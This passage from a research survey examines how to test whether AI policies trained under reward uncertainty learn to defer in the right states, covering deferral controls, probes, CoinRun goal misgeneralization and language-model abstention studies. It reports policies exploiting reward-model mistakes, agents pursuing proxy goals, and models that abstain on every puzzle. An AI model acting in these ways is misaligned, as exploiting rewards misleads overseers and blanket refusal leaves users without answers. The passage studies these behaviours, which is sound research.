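The term in d is the benefit of deferring more often, and the term in t is the benefit of deferring in the right states. A policy with t = 0 can match the score of 0.1525 by deferring at random on 67.5% of all states. The score alone therefore can't show that caution depends on the state.

One way to test whether caution depends on the state is to compare the trained policy with a control that defers at random at the same rate. If the trained policy defers on 20% of states, the control defers with probability 0.2 in each state and otherwise takes the trained policy's preferred non-deferring action. Any advantage over the control comes from choosing when to defer. This control can be hard to beat. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that in the video game CoinRun, random requests for help did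 at least about as well as requests triggered by several measures of the agent's uncertainty.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve

Research on classifiers that may abstain provides standard measures. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) pairs a classifier with a rule g(x), which is 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it abstains. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which it answers, and *selective risk* is the average loss in those cases:

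coverage = E[g(x)], selective risk = E[loss · g(x)] / E[g(x)].

In the example, count acting in a novel state as an error. Each measure then answers a different question about the two policies:

| Measure | Question | Defers on 20% of both | Defers on 5% and 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How often does the policy act alone? | 80% | 80% |
| Selective risk | How often is it wrong when it acts alone? | 50% | 40.6% |
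| Missed-support error | How often does it act alone when help would have been better? | 80% | 65% |
| Unneeded deferral | How often does it defer when acting would have been better? | 20% | 5% |

The term "missed-support error" comes from *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026). It is useful alongside selective risk, which counts only accepted cases, as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) explains. Selective risk also depends on the mix of test states. If only one state in ten were novel, the same policy that defers on 5% and 35% would have a selective risk of about 7% instead of 40.6%.

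Comparing policies at a single deferral rate may also favour one by accident, so it is better to plot performance at every rate. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) raises the confidence threshold for answering from 0 to 1 and plots selective risk against coverage, with the area under the curve as a summary (lower is better). For a trained policy without an explicit threshold, the probability it assigns to deferring can serve the same purpose. Trinh and colleagues plot the reward an agent earns against the share of steps on which it asks for help. If one method's curve is higher at every rate, that method chooses better when to ask, whatever the penalty for each request.

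Danesh and colleagues instead vary the penalty for using the expert from zero to about the average reward the expert earns per step, and measure the area under the curve of reward against penalty. This measure is useful to someone who must choose an agent without knowing how large the penalty will be. It doesn't isolate good timing, because an agent that asks at random can also adjust how often it asks to suit the penalty.

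### Controls for the training penalty

A policy might pass all these tests for reasons unrelated to the reward ensemble. Perhaps any penalty on acting would have made it call about rugs, or perhaps the average reward estimate for rugs was already low. Training two extra policies from the same starting weights on the same states can help test these explanations.

The first comparison uses a *constant penalty*, which lowers an action's reward in every state by the average penalty that action receives in the real training run. In the robot example from earlier, with one uncertain floor in ten, the penalty on gentle vacuuming is 0.1 on ordinary floors and 0.9 on uncertain ones, so the average is 0.18. Gentle vacuuming then scores 0.42 everywhere, more than the 0.25 for calling the owner, and the policy never calls. If the policy trained with the real penalty does call about uncertain floors,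 the variation in the penalty across states caused those calls.

The other policy is trained with *shuffled penalties*, which are the same penalties as in the real run but assigned to the wrong states. For example, a bare floor might get the penalty that belongs to a rug whose reward is uncertain. This keeps the average and range of the penalties but breaks their connection with the reward models' disagreement. The shuffle should only move each action's penalties between states, so that calling the owner keeps its usual penalty of about zero. Each state's wrong penalty must also stay the same throughout training. If it were redrawn at every update, each state would receive the average penalty over time, and the control would become a noisy version of the constant penalty.

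If the real-penalty policy defers more on uncertain novel states than both controls, the match between penalty and disagreement probably matters. If all three behave alike, the caution came from something else, such as a default output. The three policies may defer at different overall rates, so each also needs a comparison with random deferral at its own rate.

The closest published experiment is in *MOPO* (2020), which introduced a method for learning to control simulated robots from recorded data. *MOPO* compared training with no penalty, a penalty based on ensemble disagreement, and a penalty based on the true prediction error. Both penalties clearly helped, and the one based on true error did slightly better than most versions of the method. However, the uncertainty was about how the robots would move, not about rewards. The experiment also didn't test a constant or shuffled penalty,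 so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from penalising the right states.

Work on language models gives another reason to include the shuffled penalty. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), training with random rewards improved mathematical performance considerably in some experiments and harmed it in others. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of the same model trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, and one gained more on average. Since an uninformative signal can change a model, a policy trained with no penalty isn't a sufficient comparison.

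Another useful variant consults the ensemble at test time. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation* (2022) compared penalising risky actions only in training, only at test time, and in both phases, on a task with poles of different lengths. With the penalty only in training, the agent did well near the length it had trained on but generalised poorly to longer poles. It did best with the penalty in both phases. These results aren't direct evidence about epistemic uncertainty, because the penalty was on the spread of possible returns, which is largely due to chance. But the same comparison with a reward ensemble would show how much worse a policy does when it has only its own weights to rely on.

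#### Held-out novelty and repeated training

The test must use a kind of novelty that the policy did not encounter in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a game level could find coins anywhere in the level. To test whether a policy generalizes further than this, the developers could include rugs and wet floors in training but keep all varnished floors for the test, then repeat the experiment with a different type held out.

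Researchers shouldn't use the held-out states to tune anything, including the threshold for deferring. Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds without the test environment by training a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks and having the fully trained agent act as the expert. Methods tuned this way collectively beat the others in 14 of the 19 environments. Researchers still need a rough idea of how much worse the agent will do in the test, because the weaker copy should do about as badly.

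Finally, the developers should train every version several times with different random seeds, because policies with equal training scores can behave differently in new states. They should report the slope for each seed, because if half the policies respond strongly to disagreement and half don't respond at all, the average slope won't describe any of them.

### Does the request come before the mistake?

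In tasks with several steps, the tester should record when the re-planned action first becomes deferral, when the policy first defers, and when it first does something it can't undo. A request counts as timely only if it comes before the mistake, because calling the owner is of little use once the tassels are in the brushes. *LHAW* (2026), a set of tasks with incomplete instructions, similarly labels agents that ask only after they needed the information.

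How late an agent can receive missing information and still benefit depends on what the information is. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from instructions for AI agents and supplied it at set points during the task. The figures give the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds on tasks that use software tools.

| When the missing information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
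|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal halfway through helped little, and learning about the input near the end was worse than never learning about it. The experiment used incomplete instructions rather than a reward ensemble, but uncertainty about what the user wants is closely related to reward uncertainty. Two policies that defer equally often, even in novel episodes, could differ greatly in value if one asks at the start and the other at the end.

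### Looking for the disagreement inside the policy

Testing a policy on a few hundred floors can't show what it would do on every other floor, but its internal activations may help explain what it responds to. A *probe* is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that predicts some quantity from another network's activations. Here, the probe would use the policy's activations on a floor to predict how much the five reward models disagree about that floor.

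Probes for other kinds of uncertainty already exist. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes probes that estimate, from a single run of a language model, how much the meaning of its answers would vary over many runs. The probes in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) are closer to what this test needs, because they are trained on a small model's activations to predict uncertainty labels that come from a larger model. A probe for reward disagreement should be trained on some types of floor and tested on others, so that it can't succeed by recognising particular rugs.

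A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the policy uses it. The activations contain many details of the image, and the probe itself may learn that tassels go with disagreement. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover a grammatical property from language models even when the training data made that property useless for the task. One safeguard, which *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes, is to give the probe a second task with arbitrary but consistent labels. If it does equally well on that task, its success on the first is better evidence of what the probe can learn than of what the policy represents.

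To find out whether the policy uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see whether behaviour changes. Amnesic probing does this by removing whatever the probe relied on. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists two controls: removing the same amount of random information should do less damage, and putting the correct information back should restore performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this with activation patching, which copies the relevant part of the activations from one input to another. If copying that part from the rug input to a bare-floor input makes the robot call, it is enough to trigger deferral.

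Kumaran and colleagues used a related method, *activation steering*, on the language model Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted the model's average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered new questions. Its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence to 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something in those activations controls abstention. But the researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions partly by the probability the model gave to abstaining, so the difference may also include a tendency to abstain that is separate from confidence. A test of reward uncertainty should choose states by the ensemble's disagreement alone.

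A feature can also control deferral without tracking the reward models' disagreement. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma 4 31B that affected abstention but was nearly unrelated to the direction that represented whether the answer was correct. A policy has learned state-dependent caution in the intended sense only if the same internal feature rises with the reward models' disagreement in new states and causes the policy to defer.

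### Results that can mislead

**A visible cue tracks the uncertainty.** Trinh and colleagues trained a help-seeking policy on CoinRun levels with misplaced coins, but gave it only the original agent's internal features, which apparently didn't represent the coin. The policy learned to ask for help near ledges, where the coin often was. It asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) gives a reason to expect such habits when a cue is easy to detect. A tester can expose them by varying the cue and the disagreement independently, for example by adding red borders to harmless mats.

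**The overall deferral rate is high.** A policy that always calls the owner will call about every tasselled rug, but it will also call in familiar, easy states. Its line on the plot is flat, and it does no better than random deferral at the same rate. *UCPO* (2026), a method for training language models to express uncertainty, produced nearly 100% "uncertain" answers on mathematics and text reasoning with one of its components removed. Tests that score only missed requests won't detect this problem. When *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models written rules about when to ask, they acted without a required approval in 2 of 600 cases, but handled 73.5% of cases correctly when the rules allowed them to act. The difference varied between types of task.

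**The estimator misses the new uncertainty.** If the policy then does what the ensemble recommends, there is no measured loss, and only feedback on the actual rug reveals the error. Novelty detectors can fail in the same way. Selby and Staley's original detector didn't react to the grey background until the change was severe, while their modified version reacted to a slight change. A detector that doesn't react may therefore be too insensitive.

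**Acting happens to be safe in the novel states.** *CoinRun* (2023) reports a 3.63% "overperformance" by a standard agent on its test levels and suggests that the agent may just have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, without learning to look for the coin. In the numerical example, if acting were worth 0.9 in novel states too, both policies with a 20% deferral rate would score 0.77, while a policy that never deferred would score 0.9. An easy way to check whether acting is safe, before comparing other policies, is to test each novel set with a policy that never defers.

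## Results from game-playing agents

Video games make it easy to change one feature of a familiar situation and watch what a trained policy does. The best-known example is CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

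Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Heading right and heading for the coin earned the same reward in the training levels. This ambiguity would also affect a reward model fitted to those levels, so a misplaced coin is a good example of a state in which a careful agent should hesitate.

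The same experiment shows that a policy can diverge from its *critic*, the network that predicts future reward during training and helps decide how to update the policy. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's predictions were highest just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the policy walked straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic predicts expected reward, not uncertainty, but a policy could diverge from a reward ensemble in the same way.

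### How much variety is enough?

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and random placement in more levels reduced it further. A policy that ignores the coin in that 2% of levels loses at most 2% of its total reward, so even a weak training signal changed what the agent learned. This result is more encouraging than the red-border example, where a few exceptions might not have stopped the vacuum robot from relying on the border.

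*Goal Misgeneralization* repeats the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the far right earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they had mostly been running into it by accident. Training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to prevent this.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent kept going to that corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within regions of different sizes around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

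In another maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so this is close to uncertainty about the reward itself. A vacuum robot in that position should call its owner, but the maze agent had no way to ask.

Variety in training therefore helps most when developers know what will change. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, a core difficulty is that developers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment. Moving the coin around also teaches the agent to pursue coins rather than to be careful when the goal is unclear.

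### Caution as a habit

An agent can also learn to take a precaution and keep taking it after the danger has gone. In one of the games in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, agents often destroyed all the monsters early on. This agent then kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples, though it favored shields less strongly than if it had learned to prefer them in every situation. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they collected shields no more often than a random agent once the monsters were gone.

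The agent trained on short episodes learned something close to fixed caution. It had eaten some apples and had never earned a point for picking up a shield, so its experience contained enough information to tell the two goals apart. But preferring shields worked well enough in the first 25 steps that training didn't correct this preference.

Giving a policy the relevant signal may not solve this either. In a three-dimensional game from the same study, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, a partner often showed the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it could have detected the mistake, but it kept following the partner and did far worse than a random policy. Apparently, little in its training had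 taught it to stop following a partner when rewards were negative. A policy that receives its reward models' disagreement as an input would likewise need training in which the best action depends on that disagreement.

### Asking an expert in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues let the CoinRun agent ask for help. They trained a "weak" agent on levels with the coin at the far right and an "expert" agent on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played levels with randomly placed coins and could hand control to the expert for one step at a time. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise.

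The first methods decided when to ask from the weak agent's *action distribution*, the probabilities it gives to its possible actions. They used five signals:

- the probability of the most likely action
- the network's raw score for that action, before conversion to a probability
- the probability of the action the agent actually drew
- the raw score for that action
- the entropy of the distribution, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread

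The thresholds came from the original levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was below the 20th percentile of the values recorded there. It would then ask on 20% of steps in the original levels, and it asked on almost exactly 20% of steps in the changed levels too. The rates also matched at other percentiles. So, on average, the agent was about as sure of its actions with the coin in the wrong place as in the right one. This average could hide a brief rise in uncertainty near the coin, but when Trinh and colleagues examined individual runs, they found that the agent rarely asked there.

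The agent asked for help mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. In training, the level had ended there, so one proposed explanation is that the agent became unsure only when the level continued. Help still improved performance under all five signals, even when the agent asked very rarely, and no signal did significantly better than the others.

The next method was an anomaly detector, a network that learns to place familiar observations close together and treats distant ones as unusual. One version took the raw image as input, and the other took features from the second-to-last layer of the weak agent's network. The feature version worked better; the image version barely improved on the action signals, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels.

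Asking at random did significantly better than the action signals and about as well as the detectors at the same overall rate of requests. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin. The detector that used the agent's features also asked throughout the level, but its requests seemed unrelated to the coin.

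Two helpers were trained directly on the changed levels, with the expert available, to see how much better an agent could do. At each step, a helper chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One helper received the raw image as input, and the other received the weak agent's features.

| Helper's input | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
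| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both helpers far outperformed every other method and even did better than the expert playing alone. The first consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The second, described in the previous section, asked for help near ledges, which let the expert steer it to a good landing spot.

#### Did the agent's features leave out the coin?

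Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's features don't represent the coin at all. They think the training algorithm failed to capture parts of the game that weren't immediately relevant to reward, and that any method that relies on these features to decide when to ask will have the same limitation. Training might have this effect because, when the coin is always at the far right, an agent can reach it by continuing to the right.

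The inference is plausible but not certain. Ledges were a useful cue, so the second helper might have relied on them even if the features contained a faint trace of the coin. Langosco and colleagues' critic barely responded to the coin, which supports the inference. But their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it completely would have, so at least some of them may have detected it slightly. Training a probe to find the coin in the features would test this more directly.

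### Would pessimistic training have helped?

Trinh and colleagues' study shows that a policy may lack the features it needs to respond to a new situation. The agents trained on ordinary reward, so the study does not test whether training on a pessimistic objective would create those features.

A pessimistic objective would probably have made little difference on the original CoinRun levels. Suppose an ensemble of reward models learned from levels with the coin at the far right. Some models might reward reaching the coin and others reaching the wall, but both happen together in those levels. The models would therefore agree, the penalty for disagreement would be close to zero, and the policy would have no additional reason to represent the coin. The models would disagree only about levels with the coin somewhere else. If the policy also trained on some of those levels, and the reward models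 got no feedback on them, the penalty would depend on where the coin was, so the policy would have a reason to detect it.

*CoinRun*, a company's report on its own proprietary method, describes a related setup. An agent first learned from levels with the coin at the far right, then explored 50 changed levels without receiving any reward. The method then produced two hypotheses about what was rewarded: reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. In another version, a person picked the correct hypothesis after looking at an image typical of each, and the agent then trained on it in the changed levels. The table gives the share of 50,000 new levels in which each agent got the coin.

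| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Trained only on the original levels | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Uses the hypothesis a person picked | 71.70% |

Using both reward hypotheses raised the success rate by about six percentage points, and a single answer from a person raised it by another six. The second gain fits the argument that an uncertain agent should ask. But the method wasn't pessimistic, because it averaged the hypotheses without penalising disagreement between them. The published description also doesn't explain how the algorithm finds its hypotheses. The result is useful evidence that keeping more than one reward hypothesis can help, but because the agents continued to learn on changed levels, it provides little evidence about how a policy responds when it first faces one.

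*Goal Misgeneralization* suggests a similar remedy of keeping every function that fits the training data and deferring to people wherever the functions disagree. It warns that a system that acts only when all the functions agree may be too conservative. Like an ensemble consulted at deployment, this remedy requires keeping the alternatives available after training.

### Nineteen more environments

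CoinRun might be an unusual case, because the coin is small and moving it changes little else. Danesh and colleagues found some of the same problems in a larger comparison using their benchmark, YRC-Bench, which includes three grid puzzles, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. The test versions might have a larger maze, a harder level or blocks in different colours. The reward function stays the same, so the uncertainty is mainly about how to do the task rather than what counts as success.

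The agent can hand control to the expert and take it back. It learns when to do so without access to the expert or the test tasks. The researchers compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking the expert at random, at a rate chosen in advance through simulated tests, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

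Danesh and colleagues then looked for the cause. Each method produces a set of candidate rules for when to ask for help, then chooses one. Choosing with full knowledge of each candidate's test performance helped little in most environments. Replacing the candidates with neural networks trained in the test environment improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. The main weakness was therefore in the candidates, because a single threshold on confidence or novelty was often too simple to describe when the agent needed help.

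Among the networks trained in the test environment, those whose inputs included the raw observation performed better in 15 of the 19 environments than those given only the agent's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues take this to suggest that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't acquire useful uncertainty information that is easy to extract. This claim is weaker than saying the information is missing, but it is based on many more tasks than the CoinRun result.

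The two studies had different results for anomaly detectors. In the benchmark, signals from the action distribution did significantly better than the detector in 10 environments, whereas in Trinh and colleagues' study the detectors did better. Danesh and colleagues did not tune the detector's default settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They also suggest that simple signals are often enough when a change mainly affects how the agent behaves rather than how the environment looks. A misplaced coin barely changes the agent's behaviour until it is too late, so it may be particularly hard for those signals to detect.

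### Robots that learn when to ask

Robots can do better when someone labels the moments when they need help. *INSIGHT* (2025) used such labels to train a separate model to detect when a robot policy that takes in images and instructions should ask for help. The table compares two versions of this model with an entropy-based method, in situations like those used for training.

| | Share of requests that were needed | Share of needed requests that were made |
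|---|---|---|
| Trained with strong supervision | 80% | 78% |
| Trained with weak supervision | 85% | 19% |
| Entropy | 32% | 82% |

Together with the accuracies *INSIGHT* reports, these numbers imply that the robot needed help in about 27% of cases. The same share of its requests would have been needed if it had asked at random, so the 32% for entropy is only a small improvement. The strongly supervised model chose much better moments to ask, but its advantage came from training on labels for what it had to predict, which a policy trained on pessimistic scores doesn't get. Its results in familiar situations also don't establish how it would do in unfamiliar ones.

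*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) studied how a simulated walker responds when conditions change. The walker could distinguish changed conditions from familiar ones, but this did not guarantee that it would change its actions usefully. A version with the same architecture but a weaker training signal did not hold up under rigorous evaluation. The walker had to find a better way to walk, which is harder than calling for help.

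### The missing test of pessimistic policies

None of these studies trains a control policy with an uncertainty penalty, removes the uncertainty estimator, and then measures how cautious the policy is in unfamiliar states. *MOPO* and the pole-balancing task are among the closest, but their penalties did not target epistemic uncertainty about rewards. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's gardening robot is also close, but it could practise on the unfamiliar plants beforehand.

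CoinRun would suit the missing experiment, which would test whether a policy trained under reward uncertainty responds to a new kind of uncertainty. The reward models would get feedback only on levels with the coin at the far right. The policy would train on their pessimistic scores in levels with the coin in many places, and could ask an expert for help. The test levels would contain a different change that the reward models had been confirmed to disagree about, such as a coin and a gem that force a choice between shape and colour. The helper that took in raw images asked at the right moments, so an image of a CoinRun level contains enough information to detect a misplaced coin. But that helper learned from the true reward in the changed levels, while a pessimistic policy would have to learn when to ask from the penalty in its scores.

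## Results from language models

A game-playing agent needs a special action to ask for help, but a language model can defer in ordinary words, by saying that it doesn't know or by asking what the user wants. Two lines of research bear on whether language models defer at the right moments. In one, researchers train models against reward models that may be wrong, and mostly measure how good the replies are. In the other, researchers train models to abstain from questions they can't answer, using a reward that the researchers know exactly. Neither line therefore provides much evidence on whether training with an uncertain reward teaches a language model when to defer.

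### Training against uncertain reward models

Coste et al. (2023) and Eisenstein et al. (2023) tested whether pessimism keeps a policy from exploiting its reward model's mistakes. Both found that ensembles of reward models helped, but Eisenstein et al. found that policies could still exploit mistakes shared by all the models in an ensemble. Both groups judged policies by the quality of their replies and did not measure whether the policies became more careful on unfamiliar prompts.

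Banerjee and colleagues use the ensemble differently. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy has the same weight for every reply. They replace that weight with the variance of the reward estimate, so a reply y to a prompt x contributes

r − σ² · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where r is the estimated reward, σ² is its variance, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting policy. Where the reward is uncertain, the policy should stay close to what it would have said before training. That is careful only if the starting policy is a safe fallback.

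Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times with each method, using ten reward models, and scored the results with a larger reward model. The average reward was about the same, but the share of policies that did worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. In six further comparisons with newer models, another language model supplied the uncertainty by estimating the range of scores that a diverse population would give a text for its aesthetic value. The share fell every time, in the best case from 36% to 7%. Banerjee and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 for the three smallest reductions, such as 48% to 41%, but a standard test with 80 policies per method gives about 0.2, so these reductions could be due to chance.

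It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from being more cautious where the reward was more uncertain. In one of these comparisons, σ had a variance of 17 across the data, so the average of σ² must have been at least 17. If training followed the published algorithm, the penalty for leaving the starting policy was on average at least 17 times as heavy as in the ordinary version. A heavier penalty alone could make the 80 policies more alike. Narrowing the range of possible scores shrank the advantage over ordinary training, but it reduced both the variation in σ and the average penalty. Training with a constant penalty of the same average weight would separate the two explanations.

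#### Spreading bets instead of holding back

A policy can also respond to reward uncertainty by varying its replies. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called ROSA that draws several replies to each prompt and scores the set under each possible reward function by its best member:

J(π) = E_R E_{y₁, …, yₙ} [max(R(y₁), …, R(yₙ))].

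Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and one rewards only reply A while the other rewards only reply B. A policy that always gives A scores 0.5. A policy that gives two replies (n = 2), picking A or B at random each time, scores 0.75, because the set includes the rewarded reply three times out of four. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy in such cases divides its probability equally among the rewarded replies.

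GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA on MATH, a set of competition problems, against two pessimistic objectives, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation. Eight judges each scored an answer 1 if it matched their own target and 0 otherwise. Only six, three or one of the judges had the correct target, and the policy wasn't told which. The researchers report that ROSA was more robust to the judges with wrong targets than ordinary training or either pessimistic objective.

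Pessimism works poorly here for an arithmetic reason. If a share p of the judges accepts an answer, the answer's mean score is p and the standard deviation of its scores is √(p(1 − p)).

| Judges with the correct target | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.375 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.21 | 0 |

These are the scores for a correct answer that the mistaken judges all reject. An answer that matches nobody's target scores 0 on every measure. The policy therefore has no reason to prefer the correct answer under the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation favours it only when more than half the judges accept it. "I don't know" would also score 0 with every judge, so with three correct judges out of eight, pessimism would favour abstaining over answering correctly. Abstaining is a failure when the goal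 is accuracy, but it could be sensible if a person is available to settle the question.

ROSA provides some evidence that a network can adjust its behaviour to reward disagreement in familiar states. In a small experiment where the state and action were each a single number, six reward functions agreed in some states and diverged in others. The trained policy spread its choices across all the preferred actions, roughly in proportion to each reward function's weight. But it had trained across the whole range of states, so the experiment did not test its response to unfamiliar ones. The researchers also tested ROSA-trained models on unfamiliar competition problems from AIME 2025, measuring the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts. A model can do well on this measure without becoming more careful, and a user who sees only one reply gets no warning that another attempt might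 have produced a different one.

Kang and colleagues' experiment with conservative reward models is still the closest test of caution on new prompts. The policy gave less detail about less familiar titles.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Perhaps a language model already knows when to abstain and only needs to hear that mistakes are expensive. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told each model that a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer cost λ points. If a model is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), so it should answer only when

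p > λ / (1 + λ).

The required confidence is 50% when λ = 1 and about 99% when λ = 100.

On school arithmetic problems, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. On medical exam questions, they never abstained in roughly 70,000 answers. Even a model that was wrong on 6% of those questions would lose about 5 points per question at a penalty of λ = 100, but would score 0 by always abstaining. On one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned that abstaining was the safest choice, then answered anyway and got it wrong.

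There were exceptions on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at λ = 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These rates are still low, given that the models' accuracy on these questions ranged from 24% to 74%. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may respond differently.

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers more reasons to withhold an answer, including missing information and false premises. According to Mohamadi and colleagues' summary of its findings, models often answer when they should abstain, and reasoning models often commit to an answer even when their reasoning expresses doubt. Training for reasoning can make models worse at abstaining. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

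### Training with a penalty for mistakes

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, and trained a separate model for each value of λ. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model on the two hardest levels of MATH. The last column shows how often the model trained without a penalty correctly answered the problems that each penalised model usually declined.

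| λ | Confidence needed | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Unpenalised model's accuracy on declined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 75.2% |

If the models had abstained at random, the last column would show about 88.5% in every row. The λ = 1 model nearly halved its mistakes while losing less than one percentage point of correct answers, so whether it abstained depended on the problem. At λ = 10, the model declined many problems it could probably have solved, but the penalty was so heavy that declining them was still better on average than answering.

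The same result was clearer on logic puzzles. A smaller model trained without a penalty was wrong on about 15% of them. With a penalty of λ = 1, mistakes fell to around 2% or 3%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. The λ = 10 model at first abstained on nearly everything, including 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but by step 300 it abstained on only about 10% of the easy ones. The λ = 20 model ended up with an extreme form of fixed caution, abstaining on every puzzle.

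The models may partly have learned to abstain when their reasoning grew long. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles and found that the models cited time or effort in 59% of them, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". The prompt included an instruction to abstain if the model couldn't reach a clear answer within the length limit. Length is a useful cue on puzzles, where hard problems take more steps, but it wouldn't help with a question that a model answers quickly and wrongly.

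### A fixed cost and a varying cost

Each of these models learned a single penalty for mistakes. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, to adjust to a penalty set in the prompt. Each prompt gives a confidence threshold τ. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. Dividing every score by 1 − τ gives the rule of Mohamadi and colleagues, with λ = τ/(1 − τ).

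Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the main tests used 0.65 and 0.85, which the model had not seen. There were four versions, or arms, of the training:

- **A** compared sampled replies in groups of four and showed each question with one threshold, repeated three times.
- **B** compared them in groups of eight but was otherwise the same as A.
- **C** used groups of eight and showed each question with all three thresholds.
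- **D** used the same prompts as C, but always calculated the reward with a threshold of 0.75.

Each arm trained on 504 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, with three random seeds. The tests used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The table also includes two systems that check answers after the model writes them. Scores are points per 100 questions, averaged over the two test thresholds.

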